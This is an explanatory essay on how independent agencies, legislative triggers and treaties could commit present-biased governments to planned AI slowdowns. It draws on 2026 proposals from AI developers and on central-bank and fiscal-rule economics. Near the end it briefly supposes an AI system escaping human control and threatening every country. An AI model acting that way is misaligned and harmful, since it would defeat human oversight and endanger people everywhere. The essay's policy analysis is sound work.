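# Independent agencies, legislation and treaties as commitment devices for AI slowdowns

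## What a commitment device is and why a government planning an AI slowdown might need one

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person or government makes now so that a plan will be harder or more damaging to abandon later. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner, 2026) puts phone screen-time limits in the same class. In public policy, the best-known example is the independent central bank. Elected politicians give it control of interest rates because they expect that they or their successors would otherwise cut rates before an election and cause inflation later.

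A government planning an AI slowdown might need a commitment device. An AI slowdown is any deliberate limit on the pace of developing or releasing frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), from a delay of some weeks or a cap on computing power to a full pause. A government may sincerely intend to impose a slowdown in a year and then, when the year is up, prefer to wait another year.

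### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In late July 2026 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), they urged the US government to slow development so that safety and security measures could catch up. A passage that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog is more guarded: society "may need the option to buy time". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination between states. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis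 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump dismissed the calls two days later.

The proposals became more specific in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He named neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but asked for legislation. He wanted the government to have the power to halt development temporarily and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable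 superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

Others want much more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

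Several of these proposals would take effect at a later date, or when an AI system crosses a threshold that none has yet reached. Whoever holds office then could reconsider them.

### A pause that always looks better next year

Economists call a preference time-inconsistent when the plan that looks best today for a future date no longer looks best when that date arrives. Living Economics' *Doing It Now or Later* gives an example. When asked on 1 February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, virtually everyone chooses the seven hours. When asked again on 1 April, most will put the work off, although the only thing that has changed is how close it is.

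The case comes from a paper of 1999. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, modelled such reversals as the result of present bias, which is extra weight on the costs and benefits that fall now. One number, β, describes how strong the bias is. A decision-maker counts today's gains and losses in full and multiplies everything later by β, so that at date t a plan is worth

U<sub>t</sub> = u<sub>t</sub> + β(u<sub>t+1</sub> + u<sub>t+2</sub> + … + u<sub>T</sub>)

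where u is the gain or loss in each period and T is the last period that counts. This is the version in *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of Duke University lecture slides, and it includes no other discounting. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β below 1 means some. The formula draws a single line, between now and later: next year and the year after carry the same weight. People with such preferences, as Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, puts it, tend to choose patiently for the future and impatiently for the present.

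Suppose a government with a β of 0.5 is considering a pause in AI development. It would lose 10 in the period when the pause starts (for example, in revenue and ground to rivals) and gain 15 one period later from avoided accidents. The figures are invented, and the units do not matter.

| Who is judging, and when | Cost of 10 counts as | Benefit of 15 counts as | Worth of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
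| The government, one period ahead | −5 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| The government, on the day | −10 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| An observer with no present bias, at either date | −10 | +15 | +5 |

One period before the pause, its cost of 10 and its benefit of 15 both lie in the future, so both are multiplied by β = 0.5. The pause is worth 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 2.5, and the government plans it. When the pause is due, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future and counts for half. The pause is now worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, so the government postpones it.

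The government can postpone the pause without thinking it has abandoned the plan. A pause in the *next* period is once more worth 2.5, so the government can set a new date in good faith, but when that date arrives, pausing is again worth −2.5. The political theorist Jon Elster described the same loop in the US Congress's promises to balance the budget. In a passage quoted in *Ulysses goes to Washington* (Reeves 2015), he pointed out that when the future arrives, it is a new present, and the old reasoning applies to it. In the example, a postponement does no harm in itself, because the pause would be just as useful a period later. But if the government keeps postponing, the pause never happens, and the 5 it would be worth to an unbiased observer is lost.

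O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their own future lapses, from sophisticated ones, who do, and they find that sophistication reduces procrastination over tasks with immediate costs. But the person in their model must do the task exactly once, whereas a government never has to pause AI. A sophisticated government in the example knows that it will refuse again next time, so on the day it is choosing between a pause now, at −2.5, and no pause ever, at zero, and it chooses no pause. At the planning stage, however, a pause that is certain to happen is worth 2.5, so a government that foresees its refusal has a motive to commit itself beforehand. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, derives the same motive for consumers who want to protect their savings from themselves.

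### Why a government might behave like this

Elections can make governments favour the present much as people with weak willpower do. Voters feel the cost of a policy before they see its benefit, and a politician who faces them in between will lean towards the present. Alternation in office has a similar effect even if every voter is patient. Suppose that a party expects to hold power half of the time and cares only about what happens while it governs. It counts today in full and every later period at one half, which corresponds to a present-bias parameter β of 0.5. Those who plan a policy and those who must carry it out can also easily disagree. In the United States at the end of 2026, for example, The Straits Times describes an incoming Democratic Congress that favours AI rules and a president who opposes broad restrictions.

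Besides present bias, a developer's strategic behavior can make it hard for a regulator to keep to an announced policy. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a developer who knows that the regulator cannot commit herself, and who may therefore stop early or press on to influence later rules. The paper calls a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no clearly better way to continue than the one she announced. A speed limit that adapts as development proceeds is the only policy that meets both this test and the paper's robustness conditions. So a well-designed rule may remove some of the temptation to depart from it. It helps less when the temptation comes from present bias, because the regulator's own weighting of costs and benefits shifts as the date approaches.

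There is also a limit to how firmly any government can bind itself. A person can sign a contract that a court will enforce, whereas a government can change the law. Reeves concludes that a government's commitments are always "reputational", meaning that it can break them and is deterred only by the political damage, which is often considerable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies the same obstacle in AI policy. It favours slowing a period of very rapid AI progress so that institutions have time to react, but concedes that credible commitments of this sort are very hard to make.

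A plan that its maker can drop without consequences is not a commitment device, however sincere it is. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's November announcement that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed.

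### Four devices, and where each one acts

A government that wants its planned pause to go ahead when the time comes can change who makes the decision, what happens if nobody makes one, or the consequences of breaking the plan.

**Delegation to a cautious authority** gives the decision to a body that weighs long-run harm more heavily than the government does, like the economist Kenneth Rogoff's "conservative" central banker. When the day of the pause comes, an authority with a β of 1 values the pause at −10 + 15 = 5 and goes ahead with it.

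**An automatic trigger** is a clause in a statute that imposes a measure when a stated condition is met, without a new vote. With a trigger, the pause begins unless somebody stops it, and a government that dislikes it by 2.5 has to decide whether stopping it is worth the trouble. A government can also combine devices. Under a law of 1988, Reeves explains, an independent commission drew up lists of US military bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days.

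An **entrenchment clause** makes a law harder to repeal than an ordinary one, for example by requiring a supermajority, and so makes the plan harder to break. A **sunset clause** ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the legislature does nothing, development restarts when the clause is in the law imposing the pause, whereas the pause begins when the clause is in the law permitting the training of large models.

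**A treaty** adds a consequence that the government cannot remove by a vote at home, because other states may respond to a breach by dropping their own limits. Many treaties also have a notice period, during which a government that has announced its withdrawal is still bound. In the example, if leaving takes one period, the government must give notice one period before the pause, when it still values the pause at +2.5 and does not want to leave. By the time it wants to leave, it is too late to avoid the consequences of a breach. The commitment technology in Laibson's model works the same way, because savers must start selling an asset one period before they receive the money.

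### Telling whether a device worked

The test for all four is whether the device held once the government wanted to do something else. A pause that goes ahead under a government that still favours it is no evidence for the device, since the government would have paused anyway. The informative cases are those where the plan had become a net negative for the people in charge and they looked for a way out. They then either carried out the plan anyway or found an override, meaning a later act that cancels, delays or waives the device. A device that never faced this situation is untested, even if its record looks perfect.

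Selection is one reason the test is hard to apply. Governments that adopt a device may be those that would have behaved the same way without it. A government with a β of 0.8 values the pause on the day at −10 + 12 = 2 and carries it out unaided. If patient governments like this one are also more likely to set up independent agencies, agencies and pauses will be correlated across countries even if the agencies had no effect. The bias can also run the other way. A government that expects to abandon the pause has the most reason to bind itself, and devices used mostly by such governments will look less effective than they are.

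The other difficulty is that governments sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Suppose that, before the pause begins, new research shows that its benefit is 8, not 15. Even an observer with no present bias would now value the pause at −2, so dropping it is the right decision. From outside, this looks just like procrastination, because in both cases the government announces that now is not the right time. Observers can try to tell the two apart by checking whether anything besides the date has changed. Present bias, unlike new evidence, produces a reversal that anyone could have predicted when the government made the plan.

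The distinction is unusually hard to draw for AI because the evidence changes so fast. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), but that it makes sense now. If that is right, waiting was sound judgement, and a binding pause in 2023 would have come too early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, rejects waiting for the evidence. It argues that researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a government that intends to pause at the right moment may well miss it. Both arguments bear on how rigid a commitment device should be. Reeves warns of over-commitment, which ties policy too tightly to one goal or approach at the expense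 of flexibility and accountability. The standard remedy is an escape clause, which lawfully suspends an obligation in stated circumstances, but a government with a β of 0.5 will also turn to that clause first when the time comes to slow down.

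## How delegation to a more cautious authority works in theory

Economists developed the theory of delegation with central banks in mind, starting from the question of why inflation stayed high in the 1970s when many governments kept promising to bring it down. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a government that makes no errors, considers the whole future and wants exactly what its citizens want can still end up with high inflation if it cannot bind itself to a policy in advance.

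One of their illustrations concerns flood control rather than money. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will not build levees, but people who understand its incentives will not believe it. They build houses, and the government then builds the levees. The government does the best thing available at each point but still gets a bad result, because people decide where to live by predicting what it will do later.

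### The inflation problem

Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the monetary version of this argument into a theory of inflation in 1983. The quadratic loss function they used has since become common, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). In the form used here, the policymaker wants to minimise

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

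where π is inflation, y is output measured from its normal level, and λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. The number k is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be. It is positive because distortions such as taxes keep normal output below the level that would be best for society. Output itself follows

y = π − π<sup>e</sup> + ε

where π<sup>e</sup> is the inflation that the public expects and ε is a shock that averages zero. Inflation above what people expected raises output because workers have already signed their wage contracts. Labour becomes cheaper in real terms, and firms hire more of it.

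The order of events matters. The public forms its expectations and signs contracts, then the shock arrives, and then the policymaker sees the shock and sets inflation. By that stage π<sup>e</sup> can no longer move, so each extra point of inflation brings an extra point of output. The policymaker goes on until the harm from a little more inflation, π, equals the gain from a little more output, λ(k − y), which gives

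π = λ(k + π<sup>e</sup> − ε) / (1 + λ)

The public can do the same calculation. The only expectation that turns out right on average is π<sup>e</sup> = λk, and putting this back into the two equations gives

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ) and y = ε/(1 + λ)

Output is normal on average, so the policymaker gets none of the extra output it wanted, but inflation averages λk, or two points when λ = 1 and k = 2. Promising zero inflation would not help, because the public knows that if it believed the promise and no shock came, the policymaker could cut its loss from 2 to 1 by choosing inflation of 1.

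### Rogoff's cautious central banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) proposes appointing a central banker who puts less weight on output than society does. This central banker has less reason to create surprise inflation, and because the public knows this, expected inflation falls. But the central banker also does less to stabilize output when a shock hits.

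Suppose that society's own λ is 1, that k is 2 and that the shock has a variance of 1. If the delegate's weight on output is d, society's expected loss, judged by its own λ, is

½[4d² + (1 + d²)/(1 + d)² + 4]

The terms in the bracket are the losses from average inflation, from shocks, and from wanting more output than the economy can sustain. No delegate can change the third loss.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Loss from the unattainable target | Expected loss |
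|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government (λ = 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| A moderately cautious delegate (λ = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 2 | 2.465 |
| A zealot who ignores output (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A government that could bind itself to the ideal rule | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

The moderate does better than the zealot because the loss from inflation grows with its square, so a little average inflation does little harm. Half a point adds only 0.125 to the loss. The zealot never lets inflation move, so output absorbs all of every shock. A delegate who lets inflation respond a little reduces the loss from shocks by 0.16. Rogoff proved the general result that the ideal delegate puts a large but finite weight on inflation. With these numbers, the best λ is about 0.14 and the expected loss is about 2.43.

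The moderate's lead over the zealot is small and depends on the size of the shocks. With a variance of 0.25, the zealot does better, with a loss of 2.125 against the moderate's 2.21. With a variance of 9, the zealot's loss of 6.5 is worse than even the 6.25 of a government that doesn't delegate. In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, Haubrich and Ritter (1995) derive a condition for a zero-inflation rule that, in this example, puts the break-even point between the zealot and that government at a variance of 8. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes a very large shock, in which a country has to inflate away part of its debt to prepare for a war and a central bank that cares only about prices would refuse to do so.

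Later economists found delegates who do better than Rogoff's. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a central bank that puts the same weight on output as society does, but has an inflation target below society's by exactly the amount of the bias. In the example, the target is −2, average inflation is zero, and the loss falls to 2.25, the same as under the ideal rule. *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, by Herrendorf and Lockwood, argues that Rogoff's delegate is still useful when wage-setters get early news of a shock, which makes the bias vary, and the terms of the delegation cannot cancel that variation.

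### When the government can overrule the delegate

All of this assumes that the delegate is independent. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, the government can overrule the central banker after seeing the shock, at a fixed cost. Suppose the delegate has a λ of 0.25, the public expects inflation of 0.5, and overruling costs 1. Without a shock, the delegate sets inflation at 0.5. The government would prefer 1.25, but it would gain only 0.56 by imposing it, so it does not overrule. After a bad shock of −2, the delegate would prefer inflation of 0.9 and the government 2.25, and the government would now gain 1.82 by overruling. The delegate anticipates this and raises inflation to 1.25, just enough that the gain from overruling no longer exceeds the cost. In a full solution, expected inflation would be a little higher than 0.5, because the public would foresee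 this increase.

The delegate follows its own judgement in ordinary times and gives way to the government in extreme ones. Lohmann found that society does best if the government faces some penalty for overruling the delegate, but not an unlimited one. This keeps most of the protection against inflation and some flexibility for emergencies. In her model the government never overrules the delegate. That makes real agencies harder to judge, because an agency that has never been overruled may be strong or may be good at guessing when to give in.

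### McCallum's objection

Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a government that can appoint a cautious central banker can also dismiss one. If the lack of any means of commitment is a real problem, he wrote, it affects the government and the central bank together as much as the bank alone. A government that would break a promise about inflation has the same motive to break its promise not to interfere with the central bank. In his view, contracts between the two "merely relocate" the inconsistency. He also denied that the problem has to arise at all, because a central bank that understands it can decline to chase extra output and still respond to shocks.

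Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, modelled the relocation argument. The delegate shares the government's preferences but pays a penalty for every point of inflation. The government announces the penalty and can change it after the public has formed its expectations. Changing it causes the government a loss that rises with the square of the change and has a weight φ. With λ = 1, k = 2 and no shocks, the formulas in Rotondi (2000), *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, give inflation of 2/(1 + 4φ). If φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 2.4 and then cuts it to 1.6, and inflation is 0.4, compared with 2 if φ is 0. Inflation reaches zero only if φ is infinite, meaning the government cares only about keeping its word to the delegate. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* reaches the same conclusion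 in a dynamic model.

Jensen also finds that delegation can make zero inflation harder to sustain when the game repeats. Without a delegate, a government may keep inflation at zero because a breach would make the public expect high inflation in the next period. In the example, this works if the government values the next period at least half as much as the present one. With a delegate and a φ of 1, it has to value the next period at least five-sixths as much. This is because the delegate makes the consequences of a breach milder, which weakens the deterrent. The delegate also reduces the temptation to cheat, but by less.

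Most of the replies concern the cost of changing the institution. Persson and Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, answer that this cost has to be high only while existing wage contracts run. Al-Nowaihi and Levine, and separately Herrendorf, argue that the public can see the terms of a delegation more easily than monetary policy itself, so it would notice if a government tampered with them. Jensen objects that they assume this visibility rather than derive it. Rotondi's own answer is that a far-sighted central banker with a reputation for low inflation will defend that reputation whatever the government does, so the cost of reappointment has to be fairly high but not prohibitive. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* also disputes the relocation thesis, finding that suitable incentive schemes allow zero inflation in economies with discount rates too high to achieve it otherwise.

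Nearly a decade before McCallum raised this objection, Rogoff considered a version of it, that a central bank is a "mere veil" which the government will tear away as soon as their interests differ. He thought it a serious criticism, but pointed to hearings, debates and other delays in the legislature as obstacles to overruling the bank. If every legislator wanted to overrule it, nobody would use these delays, so his answer depends on some people, such as creditors, gaining from the bank's decision. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, similarly argue that political institutions can slow down a renegotiation, reduce what anyone gains from it or prevent it. Their example of credible delegation is the European Central Bank.

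McCallum is right that delegation cannot create commitment by itself. It binds the government only to the extent that changing the institution is costly. But in Jensen's formula a moderate cost already removes four-fifths of the inflation, and an infinite cost is needed only to remove all of it. How large the cost is in practice depends on the country and its laws.

### An agency that decides on the pause

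In the pause example from the previous section, an agency that weighs a cost of 10 today against a benefit of 15 one period later pauses if 15β is greater than 10, or β is greater than 2/3. The agency therefore doesn't have to be perfectly patient. One with a β of 0.7 would pause, while one with a β of 0.6 would put it off just as the government does. The threshold depends on the size of the cost and benefit. If the benefit were 12, the agency would need a β above 0.83.

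A government choosing the head of such an agency cannot observe a candidate's β. The economist Matthew Canzoneri raised this difficulty with Rogoff's proposal for a conservative central banker, since the public never knows the banker's true preferences for certain. Rogoff replied that a candidate's career, friends and past statements give some indication. He also suggested long terms of office, which give officials a reason to care about later years. Long terms suit the pause better than appointing a conservative banker does, because they encourage patience directly.

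McCallum's objection applies here too. When the pause is due, it is worth −2.5 to the government, so the government will overrule the agency if it would lose less than 2.5 by doing so. If it would lose 2 and the agency can scale the pause down, the agency might impose four-fifths of the pause without being overruled. A legal delay on overruling the agency would help more. Rogoff noted that a charter the legislature can revoke is still useful if revoking it takes time. A repeal that takes one period would work like a treaty's notice period, because the government would have to start the repeal before it wanted one. If the pause lasts longer than the repeal takes, the protection runs out partway through, because the government can start the repeal the day the pause begins.

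Haubrich and Ritter show that a government that can still commit next year has a reason to wait, even if committing is better on average. In their numerical example, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion in every state of the economy, yet the government puts off the rule about 30 per cent of the time. It waits more often when uncertainty is greater. Nobody is sure how large the risks of AI are, so even a perfectly patient government has an argument for setting up an agency later. Delays in the example are short, with well under a 1 per cent chance of five years without a commitment, but this is because each year's shock is independent of the last. By the same logic, a government that could abolish an existing agency next year has less reason to do so now.

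### How far the central bank analogy goes

The inflation problem and the pause problem have different causes. Kydland and Prescott state explicitly that their result does not come from myopia. The government in their model gives the future full weight and fails because the public anticipates its policy. The government in the pause example fails because it discounts the future, and it would fail even if the public did not anticipate its choices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same distinction between inconsistency that comes from changing preferences and inconsistency embedded in the constraints.

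This changes what the delegate should be like. Rogoff's central banker has to be more averse to inflation than society is, and that distortion does some harm. An agency with a β of 1 only has to hold society's own long-run view. It would end the pause if new research showed that the harms outweighed the benefits, whereas an agency that ignored the harms would pause anyway. The agency may also be less secure in its position than the central banker. In Rogoff's account, a legislature that is annoyed with its central banker reappoints him anyway, because the public's expectations of inflation for the next period depend on who will be in charge. A pause brings no such immediate benefit when people believe it will hold. Its benefit comes later, when the government that has to put up with it may be gone.

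One version of the argument for independent central banks rests on impatience and needs no theory of what the public expects. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, points out that easier money raises output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after one or two years, so an impatient policymaker will lean towards inflation. This is the pause example with the order of costs and benefits reversed.

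Expectations may matter for AI as they do on the flood plain. Suppose a pause has a benefit of 15 and a cost of 10, but developers who expect no pause build so many data centres that the cost rises to 16. A perfectly patient agency would then value the pause at −1 and let them carry on, as they had expected. An agency that overweighted the benefit by a tenth would count it as 16.5 and pause. Developers who knew this would have no reason to overbuild, so the cost would stay at 10. The same agency would still drop a pause whose benefit had fallen to 8, because it would count that benefit as only 8.8. In this case a slightly overcautious agency is better than a neutral one, for much the same reason as in Rogoff's model.

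Central banks can also be given a numerical target. McCallum proposes that Congress choose a price index and tell the Federal Reserve to keep it steady. Anyone could then check whether it had. Rogoff thinks a rule has to be simple so that the public can see when a government has broken it, and he warns that governments will abuse vague exceptions. No comparable index of AI risk exists. Without one, it would be hard to show that an agency told to pause when AI becomes "too dangerous" had given in to pressure, or to defend the agency when it resisted.

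Mistakes in AI policy, whether too cautious or too lax, also last longer than mistakes in monetary policy. A central bank that raises interest rates too far can lower them at its next meeting, and in the model each period starts afresh. A government can lift a pause, but it may not win back the ground it lost to rivals, and nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are already public. Longer-lasting mistakes strengthen the case for a moderately cautious delegate over an extremely cautious one. They also weaken Rogoff's argument that a sequence of short commitments is enough, because that argument relies on the effects of monetary policy being short-lived.

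The goal may be the weakest part of the comparison. Kydland and Prescott assume an agreed and fixed social objective. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, considers that optimistic even for inflation. He argues that bringing inflation down hurts some groups more than others, so independence does not enforce itself. It lasts where a powerful group wants stable prices and will defend the central bank, and he thinks that group is usually the financial sector. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* says the time-inconsistency literature ignores the risks of giving central bankers so much discretion. Those risks would be greater at an AI agency, because people disagree about how much danger there is and how much progress is worth giving up to avoid it. Expertise is another reason to delegate, and *Institutions for Monetary Stability* counts it in favour of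 independent central banks. An expert agency could settle some of the factual disputes about AI, but it would have no special authority on how much risk the public ought to accept. On Posen's argument, it would also need allies with a lasting interest in slower development, but a pause would stop the companies that know most about AI.

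## How triggers and treaties work in theory

A government can keep the decision to pause and still commit itself by attaching a penalty to skipping the pause. In the pause example (a loss of 10 today, a gain of 15 a period later), a government with a β of 0.5 values pausing at −2.5 on the day, so it will pause only if the penalty for skipping is more than 2.5.

### How large the penalty must be

That figure assumes that the government pays at once. If it pays a period later, it counts only half of the penalty, which must then exceed 5. For other values of β, the same arithmetic gives:

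| β | Smallest penalty that works if paid at once | Smallest penalty that works if paid a period later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 85 |

As β approaches zero, the required immediate penalty approaches 10, the full cost of the pause, while the required delayed penalty grows without limit. A penalty that falls only on a successor, such as a fine that a court imposes after the next election, cannot deter a government that does not care what happens to that successor, however large the penalty is.

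These thresholds apply to a government that knows it will never pause if it skips the pause now. A naive government believes it will pause next time, which it values at 2.5, so postponing seems 5 better than pausing now. To make it pause, each postponement must carry a penalty of more than 5 immediately or more than 10 a period later.

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose again that new research cuts the benefit of the pause from 15 to 8, so that an unbiased observer would drop it. When the day comes, the pause is worth −6 to the government, and an immediate penalty of 7 for not pausing would make it pause anyway. A penalty of 5 gives the right decision in both cases, because it makes this government pause whenever the benefit exceeds 10, just as an unbiased government would. But setting the penalty correctly requires knowing both β and the cost of the pause.

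### What a trigger changes

Once a trigger is in place, the government has to pass a new act to avoid the pause. To do that, it must find time in the legislature, trade votes and answer critics. Because these difficulties come immediately, they work like a penalty that present bias does not shrink. The government lets the pause begin if the penalty for cancelling is 3, but cancels the pause if the penalty is 2.

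A trigger also changes whose agreement matters. Suppose a new law needs the consent of two legislative chambers and a president. Both chambers have a β of 0.5, and the president has a β of 0.8 and so values the pause at 2 on the day. Without a trigger, either chamber can prevent the pause by refusing to vote for it, but with one, the president can save the pause by refusing to sign its cancellation. If all three want to cancel, the trigger does little more than add to the work of doing so.

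Even a weak rule may affect bargaining. *Trading budget deficits for public investment* (Bergmann and Moretti, 2026) cites work by Piguillem and Riboni on budget rules that a simple majority can override. Such rules can still be valuable as a "bargaining chip".

A trigger can be a date, whose arrival nobody can dispute, or a condition that someone has to judge, such as whether an AI system has become dangerous enough to set off a pause. If the government controls that judgement, it can avoid the pause without passing a new law by finding that the condition has not been met.

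### Deficit rules for present-biased governments

Economists have studied a similar temptation in public borrowing, where a government can spend now and repay later. In Bergmann and Moretti's two-period model, a present-biased government decides how much to borrow, how much to spend immediately and how much to invest in projects that pay off in the second period. Somebody without the bias, such as an earlier government with a constitutional majority, has already capped its borrowing.

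Without a cap, the government borrows too much but invests the right amount, because good investments leave it with more to spend overall. With a cap, it cuts investment to protect some of its present spending. Even the best cap therefore gives a worse result than an unbiased government would achieve.

The numbers below illustrate this and do not come from Bergmann and Moretti. The government has a β of 0.5, receives 10 in each period and borrows at no interest. An investment of i returns 4√i, and welfare is the sum of the logarithms of spending in the two periods. The last column converts welfare into the constant level of spending that would produce it.

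| Case | Borrowing | Investment | Spending now | Spending later | Equally good constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased government | 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Biased government, no rule | 10 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 11.31 |
| Biased government, cap of 6 | 6 | 2.05 | 13.95 | 9.73 | 11.65 |
| Biased government, best cap | 5.4 | 1.83 | 13.57 | 10.02 | 11.66 |
| Biased government, no borrowing allowed | 0 | 0.54 | 9.46 | 12.93 | 11.06 |

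In this example, a ban on borrowing is worse than no rule. Bergmann and Moretti show that a ban is worse when the bias is mild but better when it is strong. A cap set at the amount an unbiased government would borrow (6 in the table) is always better than no rule. The best cap becomes tighter as the bias grows, at least under their assumptions about utility and the returns to investment. An AI slowdown could have a similar side effect. If a government caps computing power, for instance, developers may protect their products by taking computing power from safety research.

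Bergmann and Moretti assume that the government obeys the cap. Arawatari and Ono (2020), in *Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters*, let it break the rule at a price. Voters set a debt ceiling and later, when they are tempted to spend, decide how much to borrow. Each unit of debt costs 1 + h to repay, where h is the economic harm from the extra taxes. Each unit above the ceiling costs a further s, which may represent damage to the country's reputation. (The letters h and s replace Arawatari and Ono's own symbols.) Voters break a low ceiling if

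β < 1/(1 + h + s)

The surcharge is due one period after the borrowing, so it has to rise steeply as the bias grows. If h is 0.1, a surcharge of 0.4 is enough for voters with a β of 0.67 or more, but voters with a β of 0.5 need 0.9 and those with a β of 0.25 need 2.9.

Voters who foresee that they would break a strict ceiling choose a lax one to avoid paying the surcharge. With h = 0.1, s = 0.4, wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, the model gives a ceiling of 0 when β is 0.7, 50 when β is 0.6 and 54 when β is 0.5. All these voters keep to their ceilings, so a country can have a perfect record of compliance because its ceiling is lax.

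The two models have opposite implications for strongly biased governments. If enforcement is perfect, a more biased government should have a tighter rule. If the government can break the rule, a tight rule may penalize it without restraining it. Arawatari and Ono suggest that heavily biased countries should adopt strict international rules instead of writing their own, but they also infer that these countries are the most likely to break them. They advise caution about both conclusions because their model is so simple.

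Somebody also has to be willing to impose the penalty. In Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement*, the best rule is a deficit limit backed by the worst punishment that is itself self-enforcing. A government acting alone has trouble meeting this condition. Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (2024) explains that if one government breaks a domestic plan, its successor would rather start afresh than carry out the punishment, and can do so without anyone's permission. A treaty gives other countries a say in whether the successor can start afresh.

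### Treaties that bind a country's own successors

*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) argues that carefully designed treaties can take advantage of the domestic politics that can obstruct international cooperation. In one example, the model with Kessler, each government wants later governments to cut pollution but is reluctant to do much itself. This bias arises because parties alternate in office. The bias is stronger (β is lower) when the governing party is less likely to hold power in future and when it gains more from controlling the money. A government with a β of 0.5 wants its successors to cut pollution by twice as much as they will choose to.

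A treaty that takes effect next period can bind the present government's successors without burdening that government today. Harstad and Kessler note that fewer countries would join if the obligations began immediately.

In their main case, members agree on the cuts that are best for all of them together and cannot break the agreement. A group of m countries is stable if no member would rather leave and no outsider would rather join. They find that m can be a stable size only if

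m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

where β is the present-bias parameter, γ is the pollution that a unit of a country's emissions causes at home, and ε is the pollution that it causes in each other country. The ratio ε/γ is therefore 0 for a purely domestic problem and 1 when each country harms every other as much as itself.

Without present bias, β is 1 and the limit is three members. Each additional member obliges the others to make larger cuts, while a country that stays outside benefits from those cuts for free. Present bias gives governments another reason to join, since the treaty makes their successors do what they already want them to do. This reason matters most when the harm is mainly domestic. With a β of 0.6, the formula allows six members if ε/γ is 0.2, but only three if ε/γ is 1. (These calculations, and those that follow, apply Harstad and Kessler's formulas but are not their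 own.)

When the harm is fully shared, no value of β raises the limit above three members, because the right-hand side reaches only 2 + √2, or about 3.4, even as β approaches zero. A fourth member is possible only if the harm a country does to each other country is less than 58 per cent of the harm it does to itself.

Some harms from AI, such as job losses, may fall mostly on the country that allows them. But an AI system that escapes human control could threaten every country. For dangers like this, ε/γ is close to 1, and present bias does not make a larger treaty possible.

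A limit of three is less discouraging for AI than for climate change, because few states have developers at the frontier. Under the formula, if there were only three such states, all of them could join at any β. If there were four and the harm were fully shared, all four could never join. However, the countries in the model are identical, so it does not matter which three join, whereas an AI treaty without one of the leading states might slow development very little.

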